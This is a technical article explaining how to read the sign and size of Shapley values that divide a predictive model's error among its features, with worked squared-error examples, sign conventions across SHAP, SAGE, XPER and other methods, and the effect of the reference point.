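# How to read the sign and size of Shapley values that explain a model's error

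## What does it mean to divide a model's error among its features?

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among the parties that produced it. Machine learning researchers later applied the rule to predictive models, treating a model's inputs as the parties. They usually divide the model's prediction among the inputs, but they can also divide its error. Each input then receives a signed number that represents its share of the error.

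A predictive model turns inputs, called features, into a prediction. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. All the worked examples use squared error, the squared difference between the prediction and the true value, so a prediction of 7 for a true value of 5 has a loss of 4.

Dividing a model's prediction among its features is different from dividing its error. In an example from the textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, a model predicts that an apartment costs €300,000, which is €10,000 below its average prediction. A nearby park contributes +€30,000, the floor area +€10,000, the storey nothing and a ban on cats −€50,000. We can compute these prediction contributions without knowing the apartment's true price, but we need that price to tell whether the cat ban made the prediction more accurate.

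Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) gave a practical reason for dividing a model's error among its features in *Explainable AI for Trees*. They trained a model on one year of hospital records to predict how long procedures would last, then ran it on the next three years. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The fault was not noticeable in the model's overall squared error, but the share of the error assigned to the room 6 feature changed visibly where the swap began.

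### The average over all orders of joining

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates Shapley's rule with a parliament of 100 seats. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a motion needs a simple majority. A group of parties has the value 1 if it can pass a motion and 0 if it cannot. No party can pass a motion alone, but any two can. If the parties join a group one at a time, the second to join raises the group's value from 0 to 1, and the other two leave it unchanged. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each party's average change is 1/3, and party C has as much voting power as A or B despite holding only 2 seats.

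That average is the Shapley value. In general, a game is a rule v that gives a number v(S) for every subset S of the players. If N is the set of all n players, the Shapley value of player i is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where |S| is the number of players in S. The square bracket holds the change that occurs when i joins the group S. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: they can arrive in |S|! orders, and the players who come after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With two players, every fraction is 1/2. With three, joining first and joining last each have a weight of 1/3, and each of the two ways of joining in the middle has a weight of 1/6.

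Shapley proved that only this average has four properties at once:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole change between nobody taking part and everybody taking part.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same change to every group that they could join get the same value.
- Dummy: a player who never changes anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of other games, each player's value in it is the same weighted sum of that player's values in the others.

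The dummy property does not follow from efficiency, symmetry and linearity, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. A rule that splits the total equally among all players satisfies those three properties but violates the dummy property, because it gives a share to players who contribute nothing.

The formula still applies when a player makes things worse by joining, as happens very often when v measures an error.

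### The error game

Dividing a model's error among its features treats the features as players in a game, where v(S) is the loss when only the features in S are available. This is the error game, and its Shapley values are the error contributions. With all features available, v(N) is the loss of the model's actual prediction. With none available, v(∅) is the loss at the reference point. By efficiency, the error contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), not to the actual loss itself. Their sum is negative when the loss at the reference point is larger than the actual loss, even if the actual loss is large.

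A positive error contribution means that the feature raised the loss, on average over the orders in which features can join, and a negative one means that it lowered the loss. All the worked examples use this convention, but some published methods count reductions in loss instead. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) presents one such method, SAGE, in which positive values mean less error.

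### A base example

Take a model that adds its two features, so that it predicts x1 + x2. The case in question is (4, 3), so the prediction is 7. The true value is 5. Whenever a feature is absent, put 0 in its place. There are four subsets of features and so four losses:

- with no features the prediction is 0 and the loss is (0 − 5)² = 25;
- with feature 1 only the prediction is 4 and the loss is 1;
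- with feature 2 only the prediction is 3 and the loss is 4;
- with both the prediction is 7 and the loss is 4.

Two features can join in two orders.

| Order of joining | Loss at each step | Change from feature 1 | Change from feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 25, 1, 4 | −24 | +3 |
| 2, then 1 | 25, 4, 4 | 0 | −21 |
| Average | | −12 | −9 |

Feature 1 gets −12 and feature 2 gets −9. The two sum to −21, which is 4 − 25, as efficiency demands.

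Feature 2's −9 is the average change in loss over the two orders in which the features can join. When feature 2 joins first, the prediction is 0, far too low, and adding 3 cuts the loss by 21. When it joins second, feature 1 has already brought the prediction to 4, just short of the truth, so adding 3 overshoots and raises the loss by 3. A feature can therefore have a negative error contribution even though, with the other feature in place, the loss would be lower without it.

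The order matters here even though the model is a plain sum. Feature 2 adds 3 to the prediction whether it joins first or second, so the prediction contributions are simply 4 and 3. It is the squaring in the loss that makes the effect of one feature depend on the other. Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *qshap*, a description of their software for tree-based models, use an identity that makes the connection exact. Write m for the prediction from some subset of features and y for the true value. Then

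(y − m)² = y² − 2ym + m²

and y² is the same for every subset, so it drops out of every change. By linearity, a feature's error contribution equals its Shapley value for the squared prediction m², minus 2y times its prediction contribution.

We can check the identity on the base example, where the squared predictions are 0, 16, 9 and 49. Feature 1 raises the squared prediction by 16 when it joins first and by 40 when it joins second, an average of 28. Feature 2 raises it by 9 and 33, an average of 21. The error contributions are therefore 28 − 2 × 5 × 4 = −12 and 21 − 2 × 5 × 3 = −9, as before.

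Now suppose the true value had been 2. The model, the case and the prediction contributions stay the same, but the error contributions become 28 − 16 = +12 and 21 − 12 = +9. Both features still push the prediction up, but this time the push takes it away from the true value.

### One case and a whole dataset

The numbers so far are local contributions, which divide the loss on a single case. Global contributions divide the average loss over a dataset. Because Shapley values are linear and the average loss is a weighted sum of the losses on the separate cases, a feature's global contribution is the average of its local ones.

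Suppose a dataset has three cases, all with inputs (4, 3). The true value is 5 in two of them and 2 in the third. Feature 1's global contribution is (−12 − 12 + 12) / 3 = −4, and feature 2's is (−9 − 9 + 9) / 3 = −3. The average loss falls from 18 with no features to 11 with both, a change of −7. Each feature lowers the average loss even though it raises the loss on the third case.

In real data too, a feature that reduces a model's error overall can increase it in individual cases. Jiang and colleagues fitted a model to house prices in 20,640 Californian census areas. They report contributions on the scale of R², the share of a constant prediction's squared error that the model removes, so a positive number means a better fit. The model's R² of 0.765 splits into 0.466 for median income, 0.115 for proximity to the ocean and smaller positive amounts for the other seven features. Although median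 income is the most useful feature overall, its contribution is negative for the fifth and sixth areas in the data, which means it increased the error there.

### What stands in for an absent feature

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so something has to replace an absent feature. The base example uses zeros to keep the arithmetic short. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 explanation methods that work by withholding features and finds about a dozen conventions among them, including zeros, other default values, blurring (for images) and separate models for each subset of features. The choice of convention also sets the reference point, which can change the sign of a contribution. The two most important conventions for tabular data both draw replacement values from data.

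Marginal (or interventional) removal replaces an absent feature with values drawn without regard to the features that are present. Conditional (or observational) removal uses values that are plausible given the features that are present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

Floor area and number of rooms are not independent. In a hypothetical town, half the flats have 40 m² and one room, and the other half have 120 m² and five rooms. A model prices flats at €100,000 for every 40 m² and ignores the number of rooms. One of the large flats sells for €300,000, as the model predicts. With prices in units of €100,000 and no features available, the average prediction is 2, the true value is 3 and the loss is 1. With the area available, the loss is 0 under either rule.

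The two rules differ when only the number of rooms is available. Marginal removal draws the missing area from all the flats in town, so the average prediction stays at 2 and the loss stays at 1. Conditional removal draws it only from flats with five rooms, which all have 120 m², so the prediction is 3 and the loss is 0. Marginal removal therefore assigns −1 to the area and 0 to the number of rooms, while conditional removal assigns −1/2 to each, even though the model never uses the number of rooms.

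Researchers disagree about which answer is better. The main argument for marginal removal, as Beechey and colleagues report, is that a feature the model does not use always gets zero. Supporters of conditional removal argue that the number of rooms does carry information about the price, and that marginal removal tests the model on flats that do not exist, such as one with 120 m² and a single room. A model's output for such a flat may be close to arbitrary because it was trained on nothing similar. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) points out that conditional draws give more realistic data but take more computation. The disagreement seems to be largely about which question to ask. Marginal removal suits someone who wants to know which inputs the model's formula relied on, and conditional removal suits someone who wants to know which information reduced the error.

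In practice, the removal method often depends on the software's default. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models, default to marginal removal.

Two programs that both use marginal removal can still divide the same error differently, because they can average at different points. The flat example averages the predictions first and then takes the loss. Lundberg and colleagues instead calculate the contributions to the loss against each background case (the data that supply the replacement values) and then average those contributions. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) does the same for chains of models. For the large flat, a small background flat gives a starting loss of (1 − 3)² = 4 and a large one gives 0, so the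 average starting loss is 2 rather than 1, and the area's contribution is −2 rather than −1. The order of averaging affects the contributions to a squared error but not the contributions to a prediction.

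## Does a positive number mean more error or less?

A positive Shapley value means that a feature raised the quantity that the method divides among the features. A positive number means more error if that quantity is a loss, and less error if it is a reduction in loss. If the quantity is a prediction, the sign does not show whether the feature increased or reduced the error. Two programs can therefore correctly give the same feature opposite signs.

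### Losses, reductions in loss and scores

The base example divides the loss itself, which falls from 25 to 4, so the contributions of −12 and −9 mean less error. SHAP, a widely used software library for Shapley values, follows the same convention when it explains a loss. Its short tutorial *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model* explains a classifier's log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. A positive Shapley value there means that the feature lowered this probability and so raised the loss.

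SAGE reverses the sign. If L(S) is the average loss when only the features in S are available, Covert and colleagues divide

$$v(S)=L(\varnothing)-L(S)$$

which is the reduction in loss compared with the model's mean prediction. It starts at zero and grows as the features make the model more accurate. Applied to the single case of the base example, with the prediction of 0 as the starting point, the reduction goes from 0 to 21 and the two features get +12 and +9.

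Other methods put a minus sign in front of the loss. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) explains forecasts made from a window of past measurements. It treats every measurement at every time step as a separate player and divides the negative squared error among these players. In the base example, the negative squared error would rise from −25 to −4, and the features would again get +12 and +9.

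*Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022) divides up whatever performance metric the user picks, so the meaning of the sign depends on the metric. A positive value means less error if the metric is the share of correct answers, and more error if it is the average squared error.

*The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* (Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, 2022) also lets the user choose the measure. The guide to its software, anatomy, shows both signs for the same forecasts. In the guide's example, a linear regression forecasts one day ahead using 500 days of simulated data, in which the target is the sum of three predictors plus noise. All three predictors improved the forecasts, so their values are positive for R², where higher is better (+0.285, +0.268 and +0.250), and negative for root mean squared error, where lower is better (−0.414, −0.386 and −0.371).

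The sign convention can differ even within a single package. In the software that Jiang and colleagues describe, one function returns contributions to the squared loss, and another returns them on the R² scale, with the opposite sign. A user who switches between the two functions has to reverse how they interpret the sign.

Taking absolute values avoids the problem but throws away useful information. Zhao and colleagues tested this with three types of forecasting model on three datasets, training each combination three times. They ranked the inputs, then deleted them from the top down by replacing each with its training average. A good ranking makes accuracy fall early. The signed ranking beat a simpler method, which scores inputs by disturbing them locally, in 24 of the 27 runs. The ranking by absolute size beat it in only 14, about what chance would give. Ranking by absolute size puts harmful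 inputs near the top along with helpful ones, and deleting a harmful input can improve the forecast.

The test favours the signed ranking somewhat, because Zhao and colleagues used the same replacement by averages to calculate the contributions and to judge them. The advantage disappeared when they judged the rankings with conditional removal instead.

### Gaps between forecast and outcome

Some methods divide up the forecast minus the outcome, which can be positive or negative. A positive contribution means that something pushed the forecast up, which does not necessarily make it less accurate.

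Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, divide the gap between a bank's forecast of credit losses and the realized losses. The expected loss on a loan is the amount outstanding at default, times the probability of default, times the share of that amount the bank would lose. Separate models predict default, the share lost and early repayment, which affects the amount outstanding. The bank wants to know which of these models is responsible for the gap, so the players are component models rather than features. The game starts from the realized outcome, where the gap is zero, and a component model joins when its estimate replaces the realized value.

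Their introductory example forecasts sales as price times volume. The actual price is $1 and the actual volume is 10, so sales are $10. The models predict a price of $2 and a volume of 16, so forecast sales are $32 and the gap is +$22. If the price estimate replaces the actual price first, it adds $10, and the volume estimate then adds $12. If the volume estimate goes first, it adds $6, and the price estimate then adds $16. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of +$13 for price and +$9 for volume.

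If the forecast and the outcome are swapped, so that actual sales are $32 and the forecast is $10, both contributions change sign, to −13 and −9. The forecast still misses by $22, and the squared error is still 484. Someone who took negative numbers to mean a lower error would conclude that both models had helped.

Gaps can also cancel. Suppose that actual sales are again $10, from 10 units at $1, and the models predict a price of $2 and a volume of 5. The sales forecast is exactly right because the two models' large errors offset each other: the price model gets +7.5 and the volume model −7.5. The same thing can happen across a portfolio, because Mei and Lin add up the expected losses on all loans before they take the gap. An overestimate of $1,000 on one loan then cancels an underestimate of $1,000 on another. Squared errors cannot cancel this way because they are never negative.

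We can instead divide the signed gap among a model's features. In the base example, the gap goes from 0 − 5 = −5 with no features to 7 − 5 = +2 with both. Feature 1 raises it by 4 and feature 2 by 3, whichever is added first. These are the same as the prediction contributions, because subtracting the same true value from every prediction doesn't change the differences between them. Dividing the signed gap therefore adds no information beyond the prediction contributions.

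### Why prediction contributions do not give the sign

The prediction contributions in the base example are +4 and +3 whatever the true value is. The error contributions depend on it heavily:

| True value | Prediction contributions | Loss with no features | Loss with both | Error contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +4, +3 | 81 | 4 | −44, −33 |
| 5 | +4, +3 | 25 | 4 | −12, −9 |
| 3.5 | +4, +3 | 12.25 | 12.25 | 0, 0 |
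| −1 | +4, +3 | 1 | 64 | +36, +27 |

With a true value of −1, for example, feature 1 raises the loss from 1 to 25 when it joins first and from 16 to 64 when it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 24 and 48, which is 36.

The error contributions keep the ratio of 4 to 3 in every row where they are not zero. This holds for any model that simply adds up its features' effects, as long as the error is squared and fixed values replace the absent features. Let q be the prediction contributions, p₀ the prediction at the reference point, p the actual prediction and y the true value. The loss for a subset S is then

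$$\Bigl(y-p_0-\sum_{i\in S}q_i\Bigr)^2$$

Zhao and colleagues expand this square in a proof about linear forecasters. Apart from a constant, the expansion contains only terms for single features and terms for pairs. A pair's term, 2qᵢqⱼ, appears once both features have joined, so the Shapley value gives half of it to each. Collecting the terms for feature i gives its error contribution:

$$\phi_i=q_i\,(p_0+p-2y)$$

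The bracket is the same for all features. It is positive if the true value is below the midpoint between p₀ and p, and negative if it is above. In the base example the midpoint is 3.5, so the signs flip when the true value crosses 3.5.

A feature can have a negative error contribution even if it pushed up a prediction that was too high. When the true value is 5, the prediction of 7 is too high, and both features pushed it up. But without them the prediction would have been 0, which is further from the truth, and both have negative error contributions.

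In models that do not simply add up their features' effects, no single factor converts the Shapley values for the forecast into those for the error, but the true value matters just as much. The anatomy guide also fits a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to its simulated data. On one day, the first predictor raises the forecast by 0.22 and lowers the squared error by 0.06. On the next day, it raises the forecast by 0.25 and raises the squared error by 0.24. The starting forecast is 0.07 on both days. From the reported errors, we can work out that the target was about 0.23 on the first day and −0.08 on the second, so the starting forecast was too low on the first day and too high on the second.

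### Features that move predictions without improving fit

A feature's error contributions can average to zero over a dataset even when the feature changes every prediction. For example, suppose two cases both have inputs (4, 3), but their true values are 5 and 2. Feature 1 has error contributions of −12 and +12, and feature 2 has −9 and +9. Both global contributions are therefore zero, and the average loss is 14.5 with or without the features, although together they move both predictions from 0 to 7.

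Hentschel (2026), in *Feature Importance for Model Fit*, argues that this is a practical problem because people often use prediction contributions to judge which features make a model accurate. He proposes dividing the reduction in loss directly among the features, so positive values mean less error. His method moves all the inputs together in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values and records how much of the change in loss comes from each input along the way. The results are not Shapley values, which are calculated by adding features one at a time.

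In the base example, the prediction is 7t when the inputs have covered a fraction t of the distance from zero, and the loss is (7t − 5)². Feature 1's share of the reduction is

$$-4\int_0^1 2(7t-5)\,dt=-4\,(7-10)=12$$

and feature 2's share is 9. These are the error contributions with the opposite sign. Hentschel notes that his method and SAGE coincide for squared error when the features' effects simply add up, but not in general.

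His main experiment uses census records of 48,842 people. He trained a logistic regression on half of the records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. He then ranked the features on the other half, once by their contribution to fit and once by their SHAP prediction contributions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86. Next, he randomly flipped some of the true answers in the second half and ranked the features again. The correlation fell to about half its starting value when he flipped 9% of the answers, and to zero at 17%. Only the ranking by fit changed, because the prediction contributions depend on the model and the inputs, which stayed the same.

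Random flipping is an artificial way to make a model inaccurate. Correlations between rankings also do not show directly how often the signs of individual contributions disagree. Hentschel's results on unaltered house-price data are more mixed. The correlation between his measure and the SHAP ranking was 0.96 for a random forest, 0.85 for another tree-based model and 0.61 for a linear model, but only 0.10 for a neural network. Prediction contributions can be a good guide to which features improve the fit, but we need the true outcomes to check whether they are.

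Borup and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with forecasts of US inflation. They compared each predictor's influence on the predictions in the training data with its contribution to the loss on later data, and found important discrepancies. They used simulations to examine several possible causes, including overfitting (learning patterns peculiar to the training data) and breaks in the relationship between the predictors and inflation. They also propose a score for how well the two rankings of predictors agree, which a forecaster could use to check whether the influential predictors are also useful.

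### Models that predict another model's errors

Researchers sometimes explain a model's errors indirectly. They train a second model, often called a metamodel, to predict the first model's error, and then calculate Shapley values for the metamodel's output. These values are prediction contributions, even though the metamodel predicts an error.

Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues used this approach in *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models* (June 2024). Their forecasting model predicts monthly series from the previous 12 values. They measured its percentage error on each series and labelled errors above the 90th percentile as large. They then trained a metamodel to estimate the probability of a large error from summary statistics of the whole series, such as its linearity or how much its variability changes over time. For a collection of 1,428 series, the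 Shapley values showed that high linearity lowers the estimated probability of a large error.

A positive value here means that a statistic raised the predicted risk of a large error, not necessarily the actual error. Suppose a metamodel predicts a loss of 1 for a case, its average prediction is 3, and the actual loss is 9. The contributions sum to 1 − 3 = −2, which suggests an easy case even though the forecast was very poor.

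The features also differ. The forecasting model receives only 12 past values as input, so linearity cannot be a player in an error game for that model. The finding describes the kind of series that the forecasting model tends to predict poorly, but it does not identify which of the 12 inputs caused the errors.

Such an explanation is more useful when the metamodel predicts large errors more accurately. Inácio and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that the metamodel gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen series with a large error than to one without. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their best version, trained with additional synthetic examples of large errors, scored between 0.71 and 0.79 on three datasets. Without the synthetic examples, the score on the 1,428 series was only 0.52, so Shapley values for that version would mostly have explained predictions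 that were barely better than guesses.

The advantage of a metamodel is that, unlike error contributions, it can warn of a large error before anyone knows the outcome.

### A check by addition

When the documentation is unclear, we can find out the convention by adding up the contributions. Take one case whose true value is known. Calculate the loss of the model's actual prediction and the loss at the reference point, then compare their difference with the sum of the contributions. If the sum equals the final loss minus the reference loss, positive means more error. If it equals the reference loss minus the final loss, positive means less error. For the base example with a true value of 5, the possibilities are:

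| Quantity divided | With no features | With both | Contributions | Sum | Meaning of a positive number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 25 | 4 | −12, −9 | −21 | more error |
| Reduction in loss | 0 | 21 | +12, +9 | +21 | less error |
| Negative loss | −25 | −4 | +12, +9 | +21 | less error |
| Prediction | 0 | 7 | +4, +3 | +7 | higher prediction |
| Prediction minus true value | −5 | +2 | +4, +3 | +7 | higher prediction |

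The SHAP tutorial does this check for ten people. It adds each person's contributions to the starting loss and recovers the model's actual log-loss to within a millionth. The starting loss depends on the person's true answer, because the same starting prediction is closer to one answer than to the other. The check would fail if everyone were given the same starting loss.

The two losses should be clearly different in the chosen case. With a true value of 3.5, both losses are 12.25, so the sum is zero under either convention.

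The total also depends on whether the software lists the starting value among the contributions. The output of anatomy includes it in a column called the base contribution, which is 2.106 for the linear regression's root mean squared error. The three predictors' values add up to −1.172, which is the change in error. Adding the base contribution to them gives the final error, 0.935.

Contributions on another scale, such as R², need a comparison on that scale.

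A correct sum does not prove that the individual Shapley values are accurate. Programs often estimate these values from a random sample of feature orders. In the method of Zhao and colleagues, the estimates have the correct sum however few orders the program samples, because the steps within each order always lead from the starting value to the final one. A small sample can still divide that total badly among the features.

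If the sum matches neither difference, the program may be using another reference point or another loss, or it may not be dividing a loss. In the base example, a sum of 7 would show that the numbers are contributions to the prediction, and reversing their signs would not turn them into contributions to the error.

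## Compared with what? How does the reference point set the sign?

Error contributions divide the difference between the loss of the model's actual prediction and the loss at the reference point. The model, the case and the true value determine the first loss. The second depends on which reference point is chosen, and a different choice can reverse the signs of the contributions.

The base example used the reference point (0, 0), where the prediction is 0 and the loss is 25. Suppose we use (2, 3) instead, so that feature 1 takes the value 2 when it is absent and feature 2 takes the value 3. The case is still (4, 3), the prediction is still 7 and the true value is still 5. The four losses are now:

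- with no features the prediction is 2 + 3 = 5 and the loss is 0;
- with feature 1 only the prediction is 4 + 3 = 7 and the loss is 4;
- with feature 2 only the prediction is 2 + 3 = 5 and the loss is 0;
- with both the prediction is 7 and the loss is 4.

Feature 1 raises the loss by 4 whether we add it first or second, so its contribution changes from −12 to +4. Feature 2's reference value equals its actual value, so adding it never changes the loss, and its contribution changes from −9 to 0.

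Both numbers for feature 1 are correct. Changing it from 0 to 4 brings the prediction closer to the truth, on average over the two orders. Changing it from 2 to 4 turns an exactly correct prediction into one that is 2 too high.

For a model that adds up its features' effects, the formula φᵢ = qᵢ(p₀ + p − 2y) shows that the reference point can affect the sign in two ways. It can change the bracket, which here goes from −3 to +2. It can also change the direction in which a feature pushes the prediction, which is the sign of qᵢ. Two more reference points show the second effect:

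| Reference point | Prediction there | Loss there | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 25 | −12 | −9 | −21 |
| (2, 3) | 5 | 0 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | 1 | −6 | +9 | +3 |
| (0, 6) | 6 | 1 | +12 | −9 | +3 |

The references (6, 0) and (0, 6) have the same prediction and the same loss, but each feature's Shapley value changes sign between them. Feature 1 falls from 6 to 4 when the reference is (6, 0) and rises from 0 to 4 when it is (0, 6). Readers therefore need to know the reference input as well as its loss.

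The sum is easier to predict than the individual Shapley values because it depends only on the two losses. An absurd reference, such as a house with no floor area, usually has a very large loss, so the features together look very helpful. If the reference prediction happens to be exactly right, the features can't reduce the loss any further, so the sum can't be negative.

### What each kind of reference point compares

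A fixed input suits someone who wants to compare a case with one particular alternative, such as yesterday's readings from the same machine. Zeros are a common default, but a zero can be a meaningful value. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a health model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, so it treats a value of 0 as a medical emergency rather than a missing measurement. With a baseline of zeros, a patient's blood sugar of 0 would get no share of the prediction, although it would be fatal. Their example concerns integrated gradients, which, like Hentschel's method, moves all the inputs together from a baseline. With Shapley values, too, an input that equals its fixed reference value gets no share, as feature 2 shows when the reference is (2, 3).

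SAGE uses the average prediction as its reference point and counts reductions in loss as positive. This reference point suits someone who wants to know which features made the model better than a single forecast for everybody, but it can give surprising results for individual cases. Suppose the average predicted price of a flat is €200,000. One flat sells for €200,000 and the model predicts €210,000. Another sells for €500,000 and the model predicts €400,000. With squared error as the loss and prices in units of €100,000, the loss on the first flat rises from 0 to 0.01, so its error contributions sum to +0.01. The loss on the second falls from 9 to 1, so its contributions sum to −8. The first flat's sum is positive even though the model predicted its price much more accurately, because the average prediction was exactly right for that flat.

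A background dataset supplies many reference inputs instead of one. The contributions compare the case being explained with the cases in that dataset, so they depend on which cases it contains. In the hypothetical town with two kinds of flats, the model correctly predicts 3 for a large flat. If the background contains only small flats, the starting prediction is 1, the starting loss is 4 and the area's contribution is −4. If it contains only large flats, the area's contribution is 0, because the flat being explained has the same area as those in the background.

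We can also choose the background deliberately as a comparison group, to ask why a model did badly on one group of cases and well on another. But the contributions may not sum to the difference in loss, because the error game changes only the inputs and keeps the true value of the case being explained. Suppose we compare the base example with another case whose inputs are (2, 3) and whose true value is 6. The model predicts 5 for that case, so its own loss is 1. The error game instead starts from (5 − 5)² = 0, because it uses the base example's true value of 5. The contributions therefore sum to 4, although the two cases' losses differ by only 3.

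### A failed forecast of the financial crisis

Bowen and Ungar (2020), in *Generalized SHAP*, extend Shapley values to any function of a model's output, including its performance on a group of cases. One of their questions is why a model performed poorly on a given sample. To answer it, they divide

$$L(f,X,y)-L(f,Z,y)$$

among the features, where f is the model, X holds the inputs of the sample, Z holds the background inputs and L is a measure of performance. The outcomes y are the same in both terms.

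Their example is a model that forecasts US GDP growth one year ahead. Its six inputs are the growth rates of government spending, investment, consumption, exports and imports, and the volume of banks' real estate loans relative to GDP. They trained it on 1975–2007 and asked why it failed in 2008 and 2009. They used the shuffled training data as the background. They measured performance by R², where higher is better and a value below 0 means the model does worse than a constant forecast. A negative contribution therefore means worse performance.

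| Years | R² with actual inputs | R² with background inputs | Sum of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–2007 | 0.40 | −0.28 | +0.68 |
| 2008–2009 | −3.13 | −3.94 | +0.81 |

The forecasts for 2008 and 2009 were much worse than a constant forecast, but the contributions still sum to a positive number because forecasts from shuffled inputs would have been even worse. The contributions therefore explain why the model beat the shuffled-input forecasts, which is not quite the question Bowen and Ungar set out to answer.

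They deal with this by comparing the two periods and attributing the poor performance to features that contributed less in 2008–2009 than in training. By this method, they find that the high volume of real estate loans reduced R² by 38%. They had scaled each period's contributions to sum to 1, so this probably means 38% of 0.81, or about 0.31 on the R² scale.

The unscaled figures can be read differently. R² fell by 3.53 between the two periods. The starting level fell by 3.66, while the sum of the contributions rose by 0.13. On this scale, the starting level accounts for the whole fall. It depends on how well the outcomes of 2008 and 2009 fit forecasts made from ordinary years' inputs, and growth in those years was unlike what the model tended to predict. The scaling hides this, but Bowen and Ungar used it because R² divides by the variation in the outcomes, which differs between the periods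 and makes raw contributions hard to compare. The second period also contains only two forecasts, so the result for real estate loans is better taken as an illustration than as a finding about the crisis.

### XPER's benchmark

The reference point for XPER, the method in *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance*, is a benchmark equal to the value the chosen performance metric would have if the outcomes were independent of all the features.

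To calculate the value of a subset S, XPER takes the features in S and the outcome from the same case, and draws the remaining features separately from the population. If G is the score that a case contributes to the metric, then

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'_{\bar S}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_S,\,y)}\bigl[G(y;\,x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where x′ is the separate draw and S̄ contains the features that are not in S. This is marginal removal. When S is empty, every outcome meets inputs that have nothing to do with it, which gives the benchmark. When S contains all the features, the formula gives the model's actual performance.

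The AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, and its benchmark is 0.5, the level of guessing. Shapley values for the AUC show what raised the model's ranking above chance, and a positive contribution means better performance.

The credit-scoring study applies XPER to a model with ten features and 7,440 car loans. The AUC is 0.7521, so the features share a gain of 0.2521 over the 0.5 expected by chance. The amount of funding accounts for about 40% of this gain, or 0.10, and the borrower's time in their job for 18%, or 0.045. The down payment contributes almost nothing. The price of the car contributes about −20% in one group of borrowers and about +20% in another. Both groups are compared with chance, so a feature's sign can differ between groups even when the kind of reference point is the same.

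### The loss of the average is not the average of the losses

With a background dataset, the starting level can be the loss of the average prediction or the average of the losses. This choice changed the area's contribution from −1 to −2 in the example of the large flat, and it can also change a contribution's sign.

Suppose the true value is 5, the background predictions are 3 and 7, and the model's actual prediction is 6, with a loss of 1.

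| Starting level | Calculation | Loss at the start | Sum of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the average prediction | (5 − 5)² | 0 | +1 |
| Average of the losses | (4 + 4) / 2 | 4 | −3 |

If the model has only one feature, that feature's error contribution is +1 under the first calculation and −3 under the second, even though the data, the model and the method of removal are the same.

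For squared error, the gap between the two starting levels has an exact size. If m_b is the prediction for background case b and m̄ is the average of these predictions, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}(y-m_b)^2=(y-\bar m)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}(m_b-\bar m)^2$$

The last term is the variance of the background predictions, which is 4 in the example. It is never negative, so averaging the losses gives a starting level at least as high as taking the loss of the average prediction, and the features look at least as helpful in total. The gap is largest for models whose predictions vary widely.

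The loss of the average prediction, which SAGE uses, is a suitable baseline for judging whether the features did better than one forecast for everybody. The average loss is suitable for judging whether they did better than a prediction made for some other, randomly chosen case. XPER uses this second kind of baseline, which on the R² scale therefore lies below zero for any model whose predictions vary. If the average prediction equals the average outcome, the baseline is minus the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the outcomes. This explains why Bowen and Ungar's shuffled inputs gave an R² of −0.28 for the training years rather than 0, and why the contributions there sum to 0.68, the difference between the model's R² of 0.40 and −0.28.

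SHAP starts from the average loss when it explains the loss of a tree-based model. Its tutorial describes this starting level as the expected value of the model's loss, which fits the procedure Lundberg and colleagues described. In the example above, SHAP's contributions would sum to −3. The software can explain the loss of these models only with marginal removal.

### Why SHAP's base value depends on the true answer

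When SHAP explains predictions, it starts every case from the same base value, the average prediction, and adds the contributions to it. A loss has no single base value, because the same background predictions can be good guesses for one true answer and bad guesses for another. SHAP therefore supplies the base value as a function that takes the true answer and returns the starting loss for it.

The tutorial's model estimates the probability that a person has a high income. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the background contains two people and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. For someone whose income is high, the background log-losses are −ln 0.1 = 2.30 and −ln 0.5 = 0.69, an average of 1.50. For someone whose income is not high, they are −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and −ln 0.5 = 0.69, an average of 0.40.

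These different starting levels make the signs easy to misread. If the model gives a high earner a 0.25 probability of a high income, it misclassifies that person and the log-loss is 1.39, yet the contributions sum to −0.11 because the starting loss is 1.50. If it gives a low earner a 0.4 probability of a high income, it classifies that person correctly and the log-loss is 0.51, but the contributions sum to +0.11 because the starting loss is 0.40. Both signs are correct, because they show whether the loss rose or fell from each person's own starting loss.

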